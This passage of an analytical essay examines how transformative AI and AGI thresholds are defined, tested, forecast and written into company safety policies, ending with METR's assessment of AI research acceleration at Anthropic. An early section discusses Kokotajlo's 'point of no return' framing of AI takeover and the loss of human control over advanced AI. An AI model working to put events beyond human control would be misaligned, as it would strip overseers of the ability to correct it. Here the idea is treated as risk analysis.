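A commenter on the EA Forum version of the essay replied that the figures had in fact contained a warning. Britain's population grew by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries, and world population growth had doubled. When most people lived near subsistence, population was a reasonable proxy for output. Kokotajlo answered that a seventeenth-century observer could still have attributed this growth to recovery and noise, but he accepted that the history supported his argument less than he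 had thought. He also agreed that output in the leading countries would be a better guide than world output, and that the share prices of AI companies would be better still.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defined a slow takeoff by economic growth, wasn't convinced either. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. If companies can put each new system to work within months, growth should speed up before anyone builds a much more dangerous one. The disagreement is mainly about how long AI takes to affect output and how long it takes to put events beyond human control. Nobody has measured either delay for AI at this level.

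### The point of no return

Kokotajlo wanted people to plan around the "point of no return" instead. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines this as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could happen while the dangerous AI is still locked in a laboratory, if nobody knows how to make such systems safe and competitors are about to build their own.

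This threshold is closer than GDP to what he cares about, but it is much vaguer. It is based on influence over the future, which has no unit, and its cut-off is the word "significantly". It also depends on who is trying to influence events and what means they have. A government may still have options after a small research group has run out of them, and a new safety technique could delay the point of no return without any change in the AI.

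Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence might fade over several years and that the loss might already have begun. If so, no single day marks the threshold, and people might not recognise that they had crossed it even afterwards, because they would have to know what would have happened if they had acted differently. The idea works better as advice, because people can use it without an exact date. Kokotajlo was partly thinking of people choosing careers, and someone who plans to spend eight years getting qualifications before doing anything useful should consider whether it will be too late by then.

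He defended this kind of trade. When he proposed replacing the growth-based definition of a slow takeoff, he listed five conditions, including whether small failures give warning of large ones and whether many projects share in the progress. He conceded that the list lacked precise criteria, but thought it better to refine a definition of the right thing than to settle for an exact definition of the wrong one. That is reasonable for thinking through scenarios, but less helpful to two people betting on the outcome, who need a result they will both accept.

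Economic growth is easier to agree on than machine understanding. People can argue indefinitely about whether a model understands law or merely imitates lawyers, but statisticians publish output figures every year, and sceptics and enthusiasts read the same ones. The figures are imperfect; for instance, a product that becomes almost free counts for little at current prices, however much of it people use. Even with such flaws in the data, growth of 30 percent a year would be hard to miss.

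Slow adoption makes economic growth a poor warning sign for people trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the delay itself matters to others. A finance minister planning pensions or a worker deciding whether to retrain needs to know whether employers will take three years or thirty to use what AI can do, because an AI that stays in the laboratory hasn't transformed their world.

### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

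Recent work has mostly gone back to defining the threshold by abilities. Restrepo (2025), in a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, starts from AGI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He then derives the economic effects from a model instead of including them in the definition. As computing power expands, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, workers' share of income falls towards zero, and growth comes from adding more computing power. AI could meet this definition without causing explosive growth. If the world's stock of chips grew by only 10 percent a year, output would eventually grow at about that rate, well short of Davidson's 30 percent.

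Davidson's later work also measures AI capability by the tasks it can do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, he and his co-authors imagine AI doing 20 percent of workers' tasks in every sector, including research, and ask what feedback would follow. AI Futures Project's forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), also uses tasks. It predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will greatly surpass the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and neither milestone includes a growth rate.

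Economists still disagree widely about how much AI will affect economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, with others who think growth above 30 percent a year is plausible. Acemoglu's figure comes to about 0.2 percent a year, too little to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

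World output was still growing at about 3 percent a year in 2025, so Davidson's threshold has not been reached. In 2020, people told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to world growth of 8 percent by 2025, since progress is usually gradual. Growth came nowhere near 8 percent, so anyone who accepts that reasoning should now think transformative AI by 2032 is less likely. Kokotajlo rejected the reasoning because he expected growth to lag behind AI and then rise abruptly. The growth figures are weak evidence about whether Cotra's threshold has been reached, since employers are still far from using AI everywhere it would be profitable.

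### Is there a middle ground?

Some people think the choice of threshold hardly matters because no middle ground between ordinary technology and a radically different world could last. They often object to forecasts in which AI transforms one industry and leaves everything around it unchanged. For example, some animal advocates expect advanced AI to make cultivated meat cheap, but also expect farm lobbies to keep getting it banned. An AI able to outdo the world's food scientists, they argue, would probably outdo its lobbyists and lawyers too. On this view, either AI progress stalls before that point, or politics, work and law change as well. If this is right, the world would pass 20 percent growth, 30 percent growth and most other proposed thresholds in quick succession.

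The argument is strongest for AI that can do everything people do, and much weaker for AI that excels at desk work but can't do physical work such as fixing a roof. It also assumes that adoption is quick. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and the time when AI actually does half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50 percent chance that it will be shorter than ten. That leaves a 50 percent chance of a decade or more in which AI could do most knowledge jobs but does fewer than half of them, unless something stranger happens first.

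A speaker in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* describes two camps with a spectrum of positions between them. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such camps are divided less by technical facts than by beliefs about how history works, such as whether technological change keeps accelerating and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. If so, a better definition of transformative AI would help the two sides set the terms of a bet, but it wouldn't do much to bring their probability estimates closer together.

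## Can the threshold be written as a list of abilities?

Developers can test a system's abilities before deployment, so a threshold based on abilities can give earlier warning than one based on economic growth. Such a threshold is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Testing for it requires choosing which people to compare the system with, which tasks to use, and how to combine the results. Four well-known definitions differ widely on these choices.

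### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The humans are presumably the people who do the work now, but the charter doesn't specify whether the AI has to outperform the average worker or the best one. "Economically valuable" suggests weighting tasks by money, which would exclude unpaid work such as raising one's own children. "Most" could refer to wages, hours or occupations. Physical work counts too, so an AI confined to a computer might not qualify, however intelligent it was. Toner quotes a looser definition that OpenAI has also used, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

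The charter included no test, but OpenAI has since built one for part of the work the charter covers. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing each on a real piece of work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Writing care plans is only a small part of a nurse's job, so an AI could do it excellently without being able to do the rest.

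Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, compare AI systems with skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a "Competent" AGI as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The AI systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the tasks as a wide range of non-physical ones, including learning new skills. The scheme has no fixed list of tasks, so it has no set of weights for them.

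The levels divide performance finely but sort breadth into only two categories, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task an AI has mastered. The levels also lacked a way to measure them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind scheme, acknowledged that existing tests did not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI soundly with people.

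*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, came closest to supplying a test. It divides the mind of a well-educated adult into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
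| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new things | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving things accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights to reward breadth, so speed at simple tasks, such as reacting quickly, counts for as much as all of mathematics. They specified kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and people mark the results by hand, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. They left out physical skills and warned that the score does not predict how many jobs AI will automate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades families of AGI definitions against set criteria,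 gives this one high marks for its tests and for clearly specifying the adult to whom it compares AI. The main complaint is that the definition does not specify whether an AI may rely on a person to prompt it.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report and the most recent of the four, sets two thresholds. AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The report illustrates the second threshold with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The year matters because people with better tools can do more. Without a fixed date, the experts could match any ASI by building one and asking it for the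 answer.

Genewein and colleagues kept both definitions loose on purpose, because they regard intelligence as a continuum. Their model for it is a score that two of the co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised in 2007:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every task that a computer could pose. V is how well the AI does on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight. Only this one of the four definitions has a principled way to weight tasks, but there is no general method for calculating K. The report uses the score as a guide to thinking, not as a test.

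Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with DeepMind's "Competent" level, but they compare AI with the median human, while DeepMind compares it with the median skilled adult. Most adults can't write a computer program at all, so an AI that writes bad ones already beats the median human at programming. It is still far below the median programmer, who is DeepMind's standard for this task.

| What a threshold has to state | OpenAI's charter | DeepMind's levels | *A Definition of AGI* | Genewein and colleagues |
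|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of valuable work | Percentile on non-physical tasks | Points across ten abilities | Performance on cognitive tasks |
| Cut-off | "Most" | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, or above everyone | 100 points | Median human for AGI; large expert groups for ASI |
| Whose abilities | "Systems", perhaps many together | One system | One system | One system, which for ASI may be millions of copies |
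| Test | GDPval, for part of it | None that covers the whole range | Specified tasks, marked by hand | None |
| When people can recognise the crossing | Before wide use, given a test | Before release, given a test | Before release | Before release, given a test |

### Why the word became less useful

Toner thinks the differences between definitions used to be harmless. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met all of them at about the same time. "AGI" also served a simpler purpose in the early 2000s, when people used "general" to distinguish a hypothetical machine from software that could only read postcodes or filter spam. By that standard, ChatGPT was already general in 2022. Since then, serious people have announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still think it is a decade or more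 away.

She advises naming the milestone one expects to change things. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses, and AI that could maintain its own supply of energy and chips would no longer depend on people. A company could reach the first milestone long before the third.

In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to the phrase "human level", arguing that people differ too much at any kind of mental work for such a level to exist. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine may have only some of the abilities that tend to go together in people. A calculator, for example, is better than everyone at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

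Aguirre responds with three grades. "Human-competitive" AI performs like an average person, "expert-competitive" AI does most tasks like a professional, and "full" AGI does essentially all mental tasks at least as well as the top experts. No human meets the last standard, which lies between what Genewein and colleagues call AGI and ASI. Two careful writers can therefore use "AGI" for machines with vastly different abilities.

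### One system, three verdicts

When an AI's abilities are uneven, the rule for combining test results matters as much as the results. Suppose an AI takes five tests, each scored as a percentile among adults skilled at that task.

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Writing reports | 99 |
| Programming | 97 |
| Mathematics | 95 |
| Planning a project | 60 |
| Learning a new job over a month | 10 |

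We can grade this system with DeepMind's labels under three rules:

- Under a "most tasks" rule, it needs to reach a level on at least three of the five. It is at or above the 95th percentile on three, so it is an Expert.
- Under an average rule, its score is 361/5, or about 72. That makes it Competent.
- Under an "all tasks" rule, only the weakest result matters. At the 10th percentile, it is merely Emerging.

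Everyone in this example agrees about what the AI can do. The average score doesn't show its failure to learn, since a system at the 72nd percentile on everything would get the same score and be a much safer choice for an unfamiliar job. Under the "all tasks" rule, a single failure is disqualifying, and few people would pass. If the developer raised the weakest result from 10 to 50, the all-tasks grade would jump to Competent and the other two grades wouldn't change.

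The results also depend on how finely the list divides abilities. Splitting "writing reports" into three kinds of writing, all at the 99th percentile, raises the average from 72 to 80 without any change in the AI.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores the ground between an average and a veto by rescoring models with a family of averages:

score = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise weak abilities more. With GPT-5's ten scores from the table above, p = 1 gives 57 percent and p = 0.5 gives 49 percent. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the zero for storing memories makes the whole score zero.

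The argument for a severe penalty is that in people, a drastic deficit in one ability usually impairs the rest. That may be less true of AI, because its owner can compensate for a weak ability by adding a notebook, a search engine or a human supervisor. The right penalty also depends on what the label is for. Anyone worried about an intelligence explosion should give AI research most of the weight, and might not care whether the system can judge music, one of the abilities Hendrycks and his co-authors include.

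Ethan Mollick, a business professor, faced this problem in November 2026 with Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI that can match the majority of experts in most kinds of mental work done on a computer. This definition excluded physical work, dealing with people and, as he pointed out, most actual jobs. He concluded that the model was "almost" there and called it "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

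### How AI overtook ARC-AGI-3

The AI researcher François Chollet has tried to avoid lists of tasks by measuring how efficiently a system learns. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had memorised the answers to a thousand exams would not meet this definition if it learned the next subject less efficiently than a human would.

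The foundation's latest test, which it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge is little help. The score compares the number of moves the player needs with the number needed by people seeing the game for the first time. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

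| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI in March 2026 | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November results come from an ARC Prize statement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two columns differ only in the "harness", the software around the model that controls what it remembers between moves. In the standard harness, every company's model keeps only what it writes down. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses old material when a game runs long. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored just 7.8 percent in the standard harness, which, according to The Decoder, discarded its reasoning after every move.

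Either column is defensible. ARC Prize expects a real AGI to cope with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI can reply that its customers use the model with its memory switched on, and that nobody tests people by wiping their memory after each move. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI declared "the AGI era" based on the 99.9 percent score. Such a declaration needs to specify whether it covers the model alone or the model with its supporting software.

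ARC Prize also made choices in setting the human baseline. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among the players who completed each level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than this median on 96 percent of levels. Only actions in the game count as moves, so no amount of silent reasoning adds to the total. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, while people were paid roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

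The foundation never intended a perfect score to prove AGI, and it didn't treat GPT-6 Astra's result as proof. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation thinks the gap between AI and people keeps shifting and needs a new test each time AI closes it. The first version of the test lasted from 2019 to 2024, and the second, from March 2025, lasted less time.

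A high score doesn't always show that an AI has the ability, either. ARC Prize found that, on the earlier versions, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' private code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code. The model had evidently seen a lot of similar material. A developer can generate millions of practice puzzles, and few puzzles will be new to a model that has trained on enough of them. For this reason, ARC Prize made the hidden games of the third version less like the published ones, so the rise from 1 to 100 percent is better evidence of real learning than the earlier gains were, though it only covers short games.

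### The same models at work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested AI on its own staff's work. In an early trial, it counted a task as done only if the researcher would want to use the result. In a larger test that followed in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 percent of the available points.

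In November, the group tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

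An average of 82 percent with no passes shows the same problem as the five-task example. A report can earn most of the marks for its data, charts and prose and still be unusable because it draws the wrong conclusion. The result also depends on whom the models are compared with, since two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is at work. Designers often build benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, not from people. Designers also favour tasks with answers that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools prepare pupils for exams. On the other hand, 11 tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the group's employees set a high standard.

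A broader test gives a less discouraging result. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real freelance jobs, which had taken people 29 hours on average, and had professionals judge whether the AI's work was as good as the freelancer's. *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*, a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen, gives the best model's success rate as 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 41.3 percent on 10 November 2026. The jobs exclude manual work, conversations with clients and projects that run for months. Even so, an AI that does 41 percent of these jobs acceptably is much more capable than one that does 2.5 percent, and Epoch's pass rate of zero can't show this progress.

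### How long a task can AI do?

The evaluation group METR measures AI ability in hours of human work. Its researchers record how long skilled people take on various tasks, mostly in software, then test how often an AI succeeds at each. They fit a curve to the success rates, which fall as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. An AI with a four-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes a person four hours, though the AI itself might finish in ten minutes.

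The choice of success rate has a large effect. A simple version of the curve is

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Take an imaginary model with h = 16 hours and b = 1.

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

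One could therefore describe this model as able to do two days' work or ten minutes' work, depending on the success rate required. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, all these horizons grow at the same rate, but the stricter ones reach any given length later. The 80 percent horizon here is two doublings behind the 50 percent one, so if horizons double every four months, a forecaster who switches from 50 to 80 percent has to make every predicted date eight months later.

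The right success rate depends on the purpose. A 50 percent rate may be fine for a program that a user can check in a minute and run again. A company that wants AI to handle its payroll needs a rate closer to 99 percent, and few benchmarks contain enough tasks to measure that reliably.

Forecasters have struggled to keep up even with the 80 percent version. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of AI experts predicted that the longest such horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, predicted 3.5 hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

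In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam doubts that these hours mean much outside the test. He argues that tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong are tidier than real work, even in programming. He points to internal OpenAI data in which the 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. It is not known whether the same is true at Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. Naam's evidence fits Epoch's results, though neither shows how quickly the gap between tests and real work will close.

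### How wording moves the forecast

If small changes of definition matter this much for testing a model, they should matter for predicting one too. The largest demonstration comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. All had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. The survey included two questions about AI that could outperform people at everything:

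- "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation.

Both questions came with instructions to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, as on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues used these to estimate a full probability curve for each person, then averaged the curves. The averaged curves reach 50 percent by 2047 for the first milestone and by 2116 for the second.

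This is hard to make sense of, because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap but suggest several explanations:

- The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations did not.
- People answered the occupations question after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
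- Some may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of 352 researchers, also found this gap, with full automation forecast to be 122 years away. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the forecast for occupations from 2164 to 2116, but the two stayed more than sixty years apart.

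Grace and colleagues also found that the way they asked for a forecast changed the answer, regardless of the definition. They asked half the respondents for the year by which machine intelligence would have a given probability of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The first group's answers implied even odds within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

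Cut-offs can have a similar effect. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's 2018 survey, published as *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019), asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks people are paid for. The median forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching 90 percent of tasks in 25 years and 99 percent of tasks in 50 years.

Researchers also misjudged which tasks AI would master last. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. The respondents thought AI was 27 years from solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Less than three years later, Genewein and colleagues cited a computer-checked AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum computers.

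The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more exact definition for its survey of April and May 2026. An AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The human standard is professionals' performance in 2025, so later improvements in their tools can't raise it. The median expert expected such an AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

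These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has, so forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. The institute had already revised an earlier report after a reader showed that the report had misdescribed answers to a question framed this way.

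Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long given roughly even odds that AGI will arrive by 2028. He means what he calls "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. That is a far lower bar than beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, so someone could consistently accept both Legg's forecast and the panel's. Some of the two-decade gap between them may reflect a real disagreement about the speed of progress, but nobody can tell how much until the same people answer both questions.

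## Can companies and governments act on a threshold?

When a threshold triggers a duty, the people bound by it have to agree on whether someone has crossed the threshold, whereas forecasters can each use their own definition of AGI. AI companies have written thresholds into their safety policies, legislators have put them into statutes, and OpenAI and Microsoft included one in a contract worth billions of dollars.

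### Three company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company plans to take once its AI has them. All three lists include speeding up AI research. Anthropic includes it because faster research could make every other danger on its list develop very quickly.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
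|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" | Time taken to produce a new generation of model | Rate of AI progress |
| Baseline | Fastest extended progress without significant help from AI | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Cut-off | Double | Five times as fast, for several months | "Substantially accelerating" |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal safety councils |

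Each policy has a second way to meet its threshold, based on what the AI can do. Anthropic's threshold applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's applies to AI that is a superhuman research scientist, and Google DeepMind's applies to AI that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

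A company whose progress had exactly doubled would meet Anthropic's cut-off but fall far short of OpenAI's. Under Google DeepMind's wording, whether it qualified would depend on what "substantially" means.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most carefully specified wording. It explains that doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, making training nine times as effective. At double the rate, training would become 81 times as effective in a year, not 18 times, because two normal years multiply the gain by nine twice. The policy also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

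The baseline has changed since February 2026, when the policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in April that some readers had taken this to refer to researchers' productivity. By July, Anthropic had removed the calendar years. It now compares progress with two rates, the one it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

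The choice of baseline can decide the result. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies started building reasoning models. Compared with the two years before that, the pace of AI progress had nearly doubled long before Anthropic's threshold existed. Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline avoids counting that jump. But the more AI contributes to research, the further back Anthropic has to look for a period without its help, and nobody can observe the rate it would "expect" without AI, only estimate it.

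### How METR measured the speed-up

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), outside evaluators from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to check where the company stood. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

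The evaluators' main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They put the models on a timeline and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, they could use the date when most employees got access. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic was making about two years of its earlier progress each year.

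Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that were still unreleased. Anyone who looked only at public models would have seen a weaker trend.

The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including every developer's models gave an estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's policy does not specify whose "aggregate capabilities" count, so it is unclear how much the 1.4 figure should matter.

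After combining these results with other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of the reasons for doubt. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks was speeding up progress further.

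Anthropic's policy also requires that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress had doubled and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the baseline. That is still enough for the policy, which doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling.

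The public can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Helping others go faster is a real danger if one worries about an intelligence explosion. A responsible company may therefore think it should not publish the evidence that this kind of threshold has been crossed.

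### Twice as fast at what?

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure than METR did. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because employees had put little effort into them. Even if the answers were accurate, employees doing their own tasks 12 times faster would not necessarily mean that the company produced better models 12 times faster.

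Suppose a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change. If the tasks have to follow one another, the speed-up of the whole is

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster.

| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
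|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |

Measuring only the accelerated half would give a tenfold speed-up, measuring only the other half would give none, and measuring all the work would put the company just short of Anthropic's threshold. Even if the fast half became instantaneous, the work as a whole would only go twice as fast. By the same formula, METR's estimate is compatible with the Slack polls. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

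Real research is less rigid, because people change what they do when part of it becomes faster. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. If some of the extra experiments are worthwhile, the formula understates the benefit. But researchers presumably ran the most promising experiments first, so ten times as many experiments should yield less than ten times as much progress. Similarly, in a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

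The amount of code that Anthropic produces is a similarly indirect measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code was as good as the old, then under standard economic assumptions the increase implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work, useful code could not have doubled. An eightfold rise would then mean either that researchers had found ways around the other work or that much of the code was not advancing research.

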